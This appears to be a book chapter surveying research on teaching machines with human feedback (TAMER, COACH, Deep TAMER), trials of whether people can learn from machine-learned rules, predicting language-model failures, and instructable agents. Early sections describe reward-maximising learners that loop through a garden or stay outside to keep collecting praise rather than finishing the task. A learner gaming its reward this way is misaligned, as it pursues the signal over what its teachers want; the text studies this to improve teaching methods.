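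Suppose the owner praises every correct step and every exit from the garden, and scolds every other step. Let praise be worth 0.5 to the dog and a scolding −0.5. A dog that walks straight home earns 4 × 0.5 = 2. But it could go up, up and right, then down through the garden and back to the start. That loop brings four praises and two scoldings, for a total of 1. One loop before going home raises the total to 3, and a dog that cares enough about future rewards would keep looping. To use reward as an incentive, people have to remove such loops by praising the early steps less or punishing the detour more.

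Thirty-nine people gave feedback on 24 single steps, each taken by a different dog, on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). For 36 of the people, the feedback on the six steps of the loop added up to more than zero, and the average total across all 39 was 1.20. Thirty-five of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing, so they did not seem to think scolding would deter a dog.

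Two teaching styles were common. Some people praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, as one would when using praise to mean "correct". Others praised any step that landed on the path, even one in the wrong direction, so a dog could earn praise by pacing back and forth.

People might behave differently with a single dog that improves. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days, and on the last day it walked the loop. The total for the loop was still positive for 24 of them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, added a version in which the dog first performed perfectly for seven days. By then, the average total for the loop had fallen to 0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. People cut back slowly on praise for a dog that had learned its task, and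 they were still praising the early steps at the end.

In those experiments, the dog followed a script. The most direct test used 180 people and dogs that learned from their reactions. Some dogs maximised reward, while others treated each reaction as evidence about which policy the teacher had in mind. In one version, a dog of the second kind started with 2,592 possible policies, all equally likely. After each reaction, it gave more weight to policies under which the praised action was right or the punished action was wrong.

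People taught both kinds of dog to stay on the path, but only the dogs that read feedback as evidence reliably learned to go into the house. The reward maximisers tended to stay outside and collect praise. Their teachers saw this but cut the praise for early steps no more than the other teachers did. A simulated teacher that mainly rewarded entering the house and punished mistakes could train every kind of dog, so the task itself did not cause the failures. The pattern held when Ho and colleagues removed the dogs' random exploration and when they replaced the dogs with pictures of preschool children.

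*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives another reason for a learner to treat praise as information. A reward maximiser should abandon a behaviour when the reward stops, much as an animal stops visiting a tree that no longer has honey. But a toddler whose mother encourages her to open a box may keep trying after her mother leaves the room. A robot that learned only to collect praise would need to be praised indefinitely to keep doing what it was taught.

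### TAMER and its model of the teacher

In 2008, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had introduced an algorithm that treats feedback as a judgment of the learner's behaviour. They called it TAMER, for "training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement". The learner builds a model, written Ĥ(s, a), of how much the person would approve of action a in state s. In its simplest form, it repeats four steps:

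1. In state s, the learner takes the action with the highest predicted approval.
2. The person may respond with a number h, such as +1 or −1. If there is no response, the model stays as it is.
3. People take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so the algorithm gives each recent action a weight w, the estimated probability that the person was responding to it.
4. The learner moves its prediction for each of those actions toward the response: Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + η w (h − Ĥ(s, a)), where η is the learning rate.

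Unlike Q-learning, TAMER does not add up future rewards. It assumes the person has already considered the consequences of each action, so the learner only has to choose the action the person would like best right now. A dog trained with TAMER therefore has no reason to loop through the garden to collect more praise later. However, the method works best if the person judges the same action in the same state the same way throughout training.

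### The same step, praised and punished

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested that assumption with another virtual dog. People had to teach it to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told them the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this and showed them an example. The bad dog cut straight across the green tiles, the alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route.

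Each person then watched three runs and reacted to every step on a scale from −50 to 50. In the first two runs, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the alright dog's detour. The first step of that run was the same for everyone, so if people judged only the action, the three groups should have reacted to it alike.

People who had seen the bad dog gave this step an average of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen the alright dog and −10.8 from those who had seen the good dog. The first group differed statistically significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. So people could praise or punish the same step depending on how well the dog had behaved before.

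MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people's feedback resembles the advantage. With V(s) for the average value of what the learner currently does in state s, the advantage is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The experiment supports this only roughly. A step that is neither better nor worse than the dog's usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, so people who had seen the alright dog should have been close to neutral, but they were the harshest group. People seem to compare the learner both with its own past behaviour and with some standard of what it ought to be doing.

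### Why the middle action changes sign

Suppose a household robot is holding a large bowl and can do one of three things. It can leave the bowl on the table, which is worth 0 to the owner, put it in the cupboard but in the wrong stack, worth 5, or put it in the right stack, worth 10. The advantage of each action depends on what the robot usually does:

| What the robot does now | Average value | Table (0) | Wrong stack (5) | Right stack (10) |
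|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table 90%, the others 5% each | 0.75 | −0.75 | +4.25 | +9.25 |
| Each a third of the time | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Right stack 90%, the others 5% each | 9.25 | −9.25 | −4.25 | +0.75 |

Early on, an owner who judges by advantage praises the robot for using the wrong stack, because at least the bowl is in the cupboard. Once the robot has learned to use the right stack, the owner punishes it for using the wrong one, and praise for using the right one shrinks from 9.25 to 0.75.

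A TAMER learner can unlearn the task under this kind of teaching. Suppose early feedback has left it with predictions of 9.25 for the right stack and 4.25 for the wrong one, and its learning rate is 0.5. When it uses the right stack and gets mild praise of 0.75, the prediction for that stack drops halfway toward 0.75, to 5.00. A second mild "good" lowers it to 2.88. The prediction for the wrong stack is still 4.25 because the robot has not tried that stack lately, so the robot switches to it, even though the owner praised both of its last two choices. The owner can restore the right behaviour by punishing the mistake, but will have to teach the same thing again.

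Training language models on people's choices between two answers avoids part of this problem, because each person compares the answers with each other instead of with an unstated expectation.

### COACH and learning from the advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH ("convergent actor-critic by humans") for teachers who judge by advantage. It doesn't build a model of approval. Each response f changes the policy directly:

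θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s).

Here, θ is the policy's parameters, π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, and α is the learning rate. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in parameter space that increases this probability fastest. Positive feedback moves the parameters in that direction, negative feedback moves them in the opposite direction, and no feedback leaves them unchanged.

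If a robot gives its three actions equal preference scores, for example, each has a probability of one third. With a learning rate of 0.3, one response of +1 raises the score of the chosen action by 0.3 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.2 and lowers the other two by 0.1 each. When the policy converts these scores to probabilities, the chosen action rises from 33% to about 40%. A milder "good" would raise it by less, but even faint praise for the right stack would make the robot more likely to choose it.

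Because people respond late and do not comment on every step, COACH also keeps a running record called an eligibility trace:

e ← λe + ∇ log π(a | s).

The update then uses e instead of only the latest gradient. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly older actions fade from the record. With λ close to 1, a single reward can reinforce a long sequence of actions.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot that used a camera image to choose a movement every 33 milliseconds. COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones, such as following a ball, but failed at the two that required combining earlier lessons. The researchers also deliberately reproduced the unlearning. They used many quick rewards to teach the TAMER robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw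 a cylinder. When shown both, it correctly stayed still. After they gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward, because the weak reward had lowered the reward it predicted for staying still.

The trainer in these tests was one of the researchers. An ordinary owner would also have to judge what the robot usually does, since the advantage depends on it. People were good at this in the scripted-dog experiment by Ho and colleagues, where their daily ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its real ability. They were worse at judging how much the dog had improved since the day before, with a correlation of 0.44, and COACH's updates depend on a judgment of improvement.

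### Larger networks and faster lessons

The early versions of both algorithms applied simple formulas to a few measurements that designers had chosen by hand. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's formula with a neural network that took the screen of an Atari bowling game as input. Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, then trained a fresh learner for 15 minutes. Six of the nine learners ended up bowling better than their trainers, and the other three bowled about as well. Standard reinforcement learning methods had failed to learn a good policy from the game's own score after at least 50 million steps.

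The trainers only had to tell a good throw from a bad one, which is how they could produce a better bowler than themselves.

Some of the success came from the design of the learner. Before any person took part, Warnell and colleagues trained part of the network to compress two screens, or 51,200 numbers, into 100. People's feedback then had to adjust only a small network that took those 100 numbers as input. The system also stored each response and learned from it repeatedly. Nine trainers who used the original TAMER on the same game made no progress in 15 minutes. The comparison shows that the same kind of feedback can work with one design and fail with another, though it does not separate the effect of the network from that of the stored responses.

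People tended to wait for the pins to fall, so their responses came two to four seconds after the throw. The algorithm did better when it assumed delays of up to four seconds than when it assumed the shorter delays Knox and Stone had suggested.

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, made a similar neural version of COACH and tested it in the game Minecraft. Trainers taught one learner to walk to a gold block with fewer than 100 responses in 10 to 15 minutes, and taught another to patrol the edge of a room. Deep TAMER needed many more responses before its behaviour began to change, and in some runs it forgot what it had learned and never recovered.

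The original COACH had a different problem in Minecraft. It sometimes kept choosing the same action no matter how much feedback it received. The update rule helps to explain why. A scolding lowers an action's score in proportion to one minus the action's probability. That factor is 0.67 for an action with a probability of a third but only 0.001 for one with a probability of 99.9%, so the same scolding has less than a six-hundredth of the effect. Arumugam and colleagues therefore added a training term that kept the policy from becoming too certain. The learner still took its most likely action, but a few responses could change which action that was. They argued that a trainer who sees no effect from their feedback will get frustrated and give up.

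### When COACH itself goes wrong

COACH suits teachers who judge by advantage, but people may teach in other ways. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) analyses two alternatives. A teacher might reward each step according to its immediate worth, or might give 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one. In both cases, the original COACH can settle on a poor policy because its updates leave out the discount factor and so count later rewards as much as immediate ones.

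Suppose that going left earns 4 now and 10 on the next step, while going right earns 10 now and nothing afterward. With a discount factor of 0.5, left is worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so going right is better because it is worth 10. COACH values left at 4 + 10 = 14 and chooses it. That choice would be correct only if the discount factor were above 0.6.

Shah and colleagues proposed a variant, E-COACH, that multiplies the update at step t of each attempt by γᵗ and does not let the eligibility trace fade. They proved that it converges under all three kinds of teaching, although it may stop at a policy that is better only than similar policies. The proof assumes that the teacher applies one kind of feedback consistently. Their tests used simulated teachers on a ten-by-ten grid, so they did not measure how well E-COACH learns from people who mix praise, guidance and encouragement, as Sophie's teachers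 did.

### What nine tiles and fifteen minutes can show

A tiny task is a good way to test an assumption about people. MacGlashan and colleagues could show everyone the same step and change only what the dog had done before, which would be almost impossible in a real kitchen. If people cannot use praise to teach a reward maximiser to walk four steps to a house, an engineer has little reason to expect the same method to work for a robot that tidies a home.

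These experiments are much weaker evidence about which algorithm an owner should have. The people who trained COACH and its neural version were among the researchers who built them. For the Minecraft tests, the researchers slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed to give themselves time to react, and they left tests with ordinary users for later. The direction of people's bias also varied between studies. Most of the feedback Sophie received was positive, whereas the two Minecraft trainers gave mostly negative feedback, and gave less of it as the learner improved. Two people are too few to show whether this was because they understood the algorithm or because the task was different.

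People's impressions of their own teaching are not a safe substitute for measuring what the learner does. The 37 people who trained the scripted dog rated their skill as trainers at 5.48 out of 7 on average, and none of them called the dog completely unresponsive, even though nothing they did affected it. If a learner improves for other reasons, its owner can wrongly conclude that the teaching is working.

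The grids were also small enough, at nine tiles, that a few runs showed teachers nearly everything a dog had learned, so they could judge whether its next step was better than usual. A household robot acts in far more varied situations, and its owner sees only some of what it does. If the owner sees it put a bowl in the wrong stack, they may not know whether this is worse or better than its usual behavior, and an algorithm like COACH would learn from feedback based on whichever they assumed.

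## Trials of whether people can understand what a machine has learned

An owner who sees only some of what a household robot does has to guess the rest. If the owner could read the rule the robot had learned for stacking bowls, they might predict its next move, spot a fault before anything broke, or get better at stacking. But people cannot always use a rule they can read, so researchers show them what a machine has learned and then test them on new cases.

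### Michie's three criteria

In 1988 the British computer scientist Donald Michie proposed judging learning systems by what people can get out of them as well as by how well they predict. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, give his three criteria:

- A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data.
- A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as readable rules.
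- An ultra-strong learner also teaches this to a person, who then performs better than they would have after studying the same data alone.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, classifies most modern machine learning as weak by these criteria, including AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

The strong criterion concerns only the form of the knowledge, so a system can meet it without helping anyone. Some early programs learned to judge chess endings with decision trees, which are charts of simple questions that lead to an answer. Anyone could read one line of the chart, but *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports that chess experts had trouble understanding the trees because they were so complex.

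The ultra-strong criterion avoids this problem because it depends on what people can do afterwards. Muggleton and colleagues defined the comprehensibility of a set of rules as the average accuracy with which people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly and putting it away. Ai and colleagues then defined the effect of an explanation as

effect = accuracy after studying the explanation − accuracy after studying only the examples.

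This comparison is demanding because people also learn from examples. If an explanation raises people's accuracy from 50% to 70%, but practice with the examples would have raised it to 75%, the explanation's effect is −5 points, which counts as harm.

### A rule that students could use but not find

Muggleton and colleagues ran the first trial to meet Michie's third criterion. Their learning program, Metagol, uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a short set of logical rules that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

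The trial used an imaginary chemistry. Students saw lists of which substances turned into which others through two reactions, q1 and q2, along with test results for pairs of substances that released energy and pairs that did not. Under Metagol's four rules, a pair releases energy if the first substance turns into a third substance, which then turns into the second, by either reaction at each step. This relation has the same structure as "grandparent", with the two reactions in place of "father" and "mother".

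The 43 participants studied cognitive science and had a good background in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical rules. The researchers asked 22 of them to find the rule themselves. Thirteen tried, and only one succeeded. The 21 who did not find it averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new pairs. After they read Metagol's rules, their average on a similar test rose to 5.24. Another 21 participants read the rules without trying to find them first and averaged 4.33, so practice on the first test cannot explain most of the gain.

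The starting score makes the improvement look larger than it was. A student who guessed every answer would average about 3, but students could also choose "don't know", and many presumably did. Even so, both groups did clearly better than guessing once they had the rules. The students were also unusually well prepared to read the rules, since they already knew the language.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 78 students, tested what makes such rules easier to follow. The students answered questions about a family tree, using rules for relations such as "grandfather" and "ancestor". Some saw rules that used the words "father" and "mother", while others saw q1 and q2 in their place. Familiar words raised scores on the grandfather problem by about 1.5 points out of 7. The benefit on the other three problems was not statistically significant.

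A program can also shorten its rules by inventing a concept. The great-grandparent relation takes eight rules if each one spells out a different sequence of mothers and fathers. If the program first defines p1 as "father or mother of", it needs only three. This should make the rules easier to learn, but a reader can't tell from the name p1 what it means. In general, the invented concept did not improve students' scores. It may have helped on the great-grandparent problem when the other names were also meaningless, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.09).

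Students who worked out what a rule meant and named it correctly did much better, averaging 5.75 on the ancestor problem, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. Abler students may be better at both naming and answering, and asking students to name the relation before answering did not generally raise their scores, so this does not prove that naming helps. Still, designers cannot assume that a shorter description is easier for people to understand. Some avoid unnamed concepts altogether, for example by using concept bottleneck models, which base their decisions on concepts that people chose in advance.

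### Noughts and crosses with and without "pairs"

A good concept can also save people work when they apply a rule. Ai and colleagues compared two programs, MIGO and MIPlain, that learned to win at noughts and crosses. MIGO started with only the legal moves and a test for a win. MIPlain also had the concept of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty.

The squares are numbered 1 to 9, from left to right and top to bottom. If X holds squares 1 and 9, O holds 3 and 5, and it is X's turn, X wins by playing 7. This blocks O's diagonal and threatens to complete a line at either 4 or 8, and O can stop only one of them.

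In plain English, MIGO's rule is that a move wins in two turns if the opponent cannot win immediately and the player will have a winning move whatever the opponent does. To check square 7, a player has to imagine O's four possible replies, make sure that none of them wins, and then try up to three moves of their own after each one. Checking one move can therefore require imagining up to 16 boards, and X has five moves to choose from.

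Under MIPlain's rule, a move wins in two turns if it gives you exactly two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. After X takes 7, X has one pair in the left column and another in the bottom row, and O has none. The player can see this on a single board.

Winning in three turns is harder to explain, even using the idea of pairs. The player must make exactly one pair, which forces the opponent to block it, and must then have a move that makes two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. To use this rule, a player has to remember it while imagining several turns ahead.

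MIPlain's designers supplied the idea of a pair, and the short rule depends on it. Sutton's argument against building human concepts into learning systems is about performance, and both programs' rules describe winning play. The built-in concept matters here because it puts the rule in a form that people can apply.

### When explanations made people worse

Ai and colleagues first used MIPlain's rules to teach people ordinary noughts and crosses in three trials, but found no consistent effect. Many adults already played well, and the youngest participants seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information. The researchers therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, which has exactly the same structure. Players take turns claiming territories on three islands, and win by holding either all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource.

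Ninety people recruited online took part. The main analysis covered the 58 who started with middling scores, 29 in each group. Everyone learned what a pair was, answered 15 test questions, practised on nine positions where they could see the right answer, and then took another 15-question test. During practice, one group also saw explanations of MIPlain's rules in words and pictures.

The explanations made no clear difference to how well people found immediate wins. People who saw explanations did better than those who learned alone at finding wins in two turns (p = 0.028). But they got worse at finding wins in three turns after seeing the explanations (p = 0.005), and ended up below the people who had learned alone. A second trial with 13 students was too small to be conclusive.

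To account for this pattern, Ai and colleagues proposed a "cognitive window", meaning that an explanation helps only if it stays within two limits.

One limit is on length. The longer a set of rules is, the more alternatives a person has to tell it apart from. If a program builds its rules from m templates and p basic concepts, with at most j conditions in each rule, the number of possible sets of n rules is at most

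mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n).

The Island Game had four templates and two basic concepts (moves and pairs), with at most two conditions per rule, so the formula gives 32ⁿ possibilities for n rules. There are 1,024 possibilities for two rules, about a million for four, and about 34 billion for the seven needed to win in three turns. The researchers estimated from people's descriptions of their own moves that the online participants could handle two rules and the students four. If an explanation exceeds their limit, people may learn only part of it and play worse than if they had worked things out for themselves.

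The other limit is on the mental steps needed to apply the rules. Ai and colleagues estimated this by counting the symbols a person would have to process. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10, and looking up one legal move as 34. An explanation should help only if using it takes less work than solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. MIPlain's rule for winning immediately takes no less work than looking for a winning square, which would explain why the rule made no difference.

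The window fits the results, but the trial is not an independent test of it, because the researchers estimated the limit on length from the same trial they used to confirm it. With only three kinds of question, they also could not separate the length of a rule from the difficulty of the problem. In a better test, researchers would set the limits first and then predict which new explanations will help.

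### High marks for explanations that did not help

In these trials, experts had to put the learned rules into plain language, which takes work for every new subject area. Language models can do this automatically, so *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could learn from what the models wrote.

The skill was finding a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. If eight parts might be faulty, a test that divides them four and four gives one bit of information, while one that divides them one and seven gives only about 0.54 bits on average. So the best strategy is to split the possibly faulty parts as evenly as possible.

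An inductive logic program learned the strategy as a set of rules. Two language models trained on code described the rules in English, and another model combined the descriptions into an explanation. Three models then scored many such explanations, and the researchers checked the best ones for errors before choosing from them.

The scoring models gave the new explanations higher marks than the expert-written templates from earlier studies, and rated the templates as lacking context and depth. But the templates had already helped people win the Island Game in two turns and, in another study, rediscover a method of sorting lists.

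The researchers then ran a trial with 150 people and analysed the results of 144. Of these, 40 learned from practice alone, 62 also saw the language models' explanations, and 42 saw short explanations by experts. Everyone then chose tests for electrical circuits, for blocked water pipes, and for finding a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

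The expert explanations may have helped the people who did best on their first attempt. Among these 56, those who read the expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those who learned alone, while the language models' explanations again made no difference. However, this analysis was exploratory, and comparing enough subgroups will sometimes turn up differences by chance.

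The models scored explanations on criteria that included helpfulness, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, which helps explain why high marks did not lead to better learning. More detail can raise an explanation's score while making it harder to remember. The experts' explanations were brief and focused on the main decision, while the language models' were better organised but wordy. The language models in this trial date from early 2025. Newer ones may write better lessons, but a high score from another model would not show that they do.

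People also overestimate how much chatbots help them on simple tasks, according to *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which reports three studies with 2,691 people. A learner's opinion of an explanation therefore can't replace a test of what they understood.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Someone who relies on a machine's advice may not need to learn the skill, but they need to know when to trust the machine. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people decide when to trust it. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

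The model was a simple formula that added up amounts for features such as floor area and number of bathrooms. Some people saw a version with two features and others a version with eight. Some could see the formula, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

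For each apartment, people first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. These steps separately measured how well people could predict the model's output (simulatability), use good advice, and correct bad advice.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature version. They would have done better if they had followed the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

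Seeing the formula also made people worse at catching a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to those in the rest of the country.

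Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. When they added a note pointing out the strange combination of rooms, the difference almost disappeared. People who could see the formula also did better at correcting mistakes in another experiment, where they had to estimate every price before seeing the model.

Showing more of the model did not make it easier to understand, either. Across the first two experiments, people who saw the full eight-feature formula were the worst at predicting its output, worse even than people who saw no formula. Few people can add up eight amounts in their heads, and this was a very simple model. A neural network has millions or billions of numbers.

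How clear a model seems is also a poor guide to how well people use it. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were a quarter of a point more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than those who saw only the eight-feature version's predictions, but they followed it no more closely. A designer who wants people to catch a robot's mistakes therefore has to test whether they do, and not only whether they find its rules clear or can predict its usual behaviour.

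### Chess ideas that nobody has put into words

In the trials so far, the machine's knowledge was already in the form of rules or a short formula. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, instead stores its knowledge in a neural network. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts can be read from this network, although AlphaZero was never trained on human games. The network may also contain useful ideas that people do not have.

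Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The search had four steps:

1. They compared the moves AlphaZero planned to play with alternatives it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that consistently separated the two.
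2. They collected other positions that fitted the same pattern.
3. They used some of these positions to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and kept the pattern only if this version improved on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They removed another 27.1% of what remained because the patterns were not distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human ones.

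Each grandmaster tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king, which later made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

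Together, the four players found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All of them improved, though by very different amounts. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

This is weaker evidence than the trial with the imaginary chemistry because it had no comparison group. The players may have improved because they had learned to expect strange moves, or because the second set of puzzles happened to be easier. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They scored each answer by whether it matched AlphaZero's. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, notes that players sometimes identified AlphaZero's move but chose another, possibly because they were overthinking.

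If the players did learn the concepts, they learned them from examples. Neither they nor the researchers could state the concepts exactly, and the researchers warned that the descriptions they offered might be incomplete. Such learning is possible partly because grandmasters already know so much about chess. A beginner looking at the same moves would have little idea which features mattered. People without that background seem to need a short rule in familiar terms, but a short rule may leave out what makes the idea work.

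Stronger networks may be harder to learn from. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50 to 65% from its deeper layers. The deeper layers contribute more to its strength, so the parts that matter most to its play may be the least like human chess.

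Language models could make this kind of teaching more interactive. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a model could give people examples of one of its concepts, quiz them and adjust the lesson to their mistakes. The final test would still be whether people can recognise the concept in new cases.

### Guessing where a language model will fail

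Most people who use a language model judge what it can do from its answers to a few questions, without trying to learn its internal concepts. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these judgments in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* People estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks.

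For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change people's expectations about the other. When expectations did change, they did so fairly predictably. For example, people may expect a model that can do college physics to do elementary arithmetic too. That would be a reasonable guess about a person, but a model's abilities do not always go together the way a person's do.

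A better model can give worse results if users misjudge what it can do. Suppose model A can only do arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. A user who understands A's limits gives it 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The same user sees B solve an advanced calculus problem, assumes it can do all of mathematics, and gives it 100 questions each in arithmetic, basic calculus and advanced calculus. B gets the 100 basic calculus questions wrong, so it makes more mistakes than A even though it is at least as good as A on every question.

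Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in real models. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes did little harm. But when mistakes were serious enough that people would use a model only where they were confident in it, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones. People had become overconfident about the larger models after seeing only a few answers. These comparisons relied on a statistical model of people's expectations, and the researchers did not watch people use the systems for real work. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

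Checking a language model's answers afterwards does not solve the problem, because people sometimes accept wrong answers as right. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024) reports a study that found this, and warns against relying on human oversight of these systems. Reading a model's chain of thought might help, depending on how much it reveals about the model's reasoning.

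People may predict a model's failures badly because the problems they find hard are not always hard for the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) shows that a simple formula applied to a model's internal numbers can predict, before the model writes anything, whether it is likely to solve a mathematics or programming problem. The difficulty recorded in those numbers differs systematically from human judgments.

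*SciPredict* (2026) asked models and human experts to predict the results of scientific experiments. The models' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Experts' ratings of how difficult and how feasible each prediction was gave a better indication. A model's internal numbers can still contain information about its chances of being right that its written answers leave out. Designers could measure that information and show it to users, who would then not have to rely on the model's stated confidence.

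Vafa and colleagues propose that the best model is the one whose successes people can predict most reliably. By that standard, a household robot that fails with every glass bowl may be better than one that fails with fewer bowls but in no recognisable pattern, because its owner can keep glass bowls away from it. An owner who can predict how the robot generalises may also need far fewer examples to teach it, as Dasgupta and colleagues showed.

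## Agents and robots built to take instruction and correction

An owner who can predict that a robot will drop glass bowls would probably want to tell it how to hold them. Since the 1990s, researchers have built agents and robots that can take such instructions during a task. Each working system shows that its design can learn at least the lessons its builders tried, and its failures often show which part of the design was too weak.

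### What a tutor wants to be able to say

Huffman and Laird (1995), in *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, started from the teacher's side. They identified five properties of tutoring that make it easy for the person who gives it:

- The tutor only has to deal with the situation at hand, and need not write a procedure that covers every case.
- The tutor can describe a different situation when necessary, as in "if the block is metal, use the magnet".
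- The lesson comes when the learner gets stuck, so it fills a real gap.
- The tutor can divide the task into whatever subtasks they like.
- The tutor talks about objects and actions in the world, and never about the learner's data structures.

McCarthy had wanted the last property in his advice taker. All five properties save the tutor work by leaving it to the learner. For example, if the tutor mentions only a red block on a yellow table, the learner has to find out whether the colors matter.

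Huffman and Laird's program, Instructo-Soar, controlled a simulated robot in a room with tables, blocks, buttons, a light and an electromagnet. It ran on Soar, a general architecture for intelligent agents, which stores knowledge as if-then rules. At the start, the robot could go to a table, open and close its hand and move its arm, and the program could predict many of the effects of these actions.

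### One lesson, step by step

The tutor types "Pick up the red block." Instructo-Soar has no action that matches "pick up", so it creates an empty one with a slot for the object and asks what to do.

The tutor sends the robot to the yellow table, then tells it to move its arm above the red block. The robot knows this action but can only do it with the arm raised, and the arm is down. It asks for another instruction, and the tutor tells it to move up. The program simulates raising the arm, finds that this makes it possible to move above the block, and stores a rule for similar cases. The tutor then tells the robot to move down, close its hand and move up, and says that the task is done.

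At this point the program can only repeat the sequence. It could not infer each step's purpose during the lesson because it had not yet learned the goal of "pick up". Now it provisionally treats everything that has changed since the command as part of that goal: the robot is at a table, it is holding the block, and its hand and the block are in the air. The program shows this list to the tutor, who can strike out "at a table".

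The program then goes back over the lesson. It simulates each remembered instruction and the steps that follow, and keeps track of the facts that the simulation relied on. Moving to the yellow table helped because the block was on it, the block was small enough to grip, and the hand was open. The table's colour made no difference. The stored rule is roughly:

if the goal is to pick up a small object, the object is on a table, and the hand is open, go to that table.

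After one lesson with a red block, the robot can pick up a green one.

The robot paused for about 11 seconds when it reviewed the whole lesson at once. Huffman and Laird also tried having it review one step each time it repeated the task. This cut the longest pause to about two seconds, but the robot then generalised only one step per run, starting from the last, so a nine-step lesson took nine runs. The same lesson took six runs when the tutor broke it into subtasks of at most three steps, because the robot could generalise a step in several subtasks during the same run. If N steps divide evenly into H levels of subtasks, the number of runs falls from N to H × N^(1/H). A 100-step lesson taught in two levels would take 20 runs instead of 100.

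### Which parts of the design the lesson needed

A program can ask for help at the right moment only if it can detect what it does not know. Soar reaches an impasse whenever its rules fail to select an action or carry one out, and Instructo-Soar asked a question at each impasse. Its robot reached fewer impasses as it learned, so it needed less help. But a slow method that works causes no impasse, so the robot never asked for a better one.

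Soar responds to an impasse by setting up a subgoal, which can reach an impasse of its own. Tutors could therefore divide a task as they wished, even naming one unknown action while explaining another. Huffman and Laird calculated that this allowed over 100 different sequences of instructions for a procedure with six basic actions, and over 400 for one with seven.

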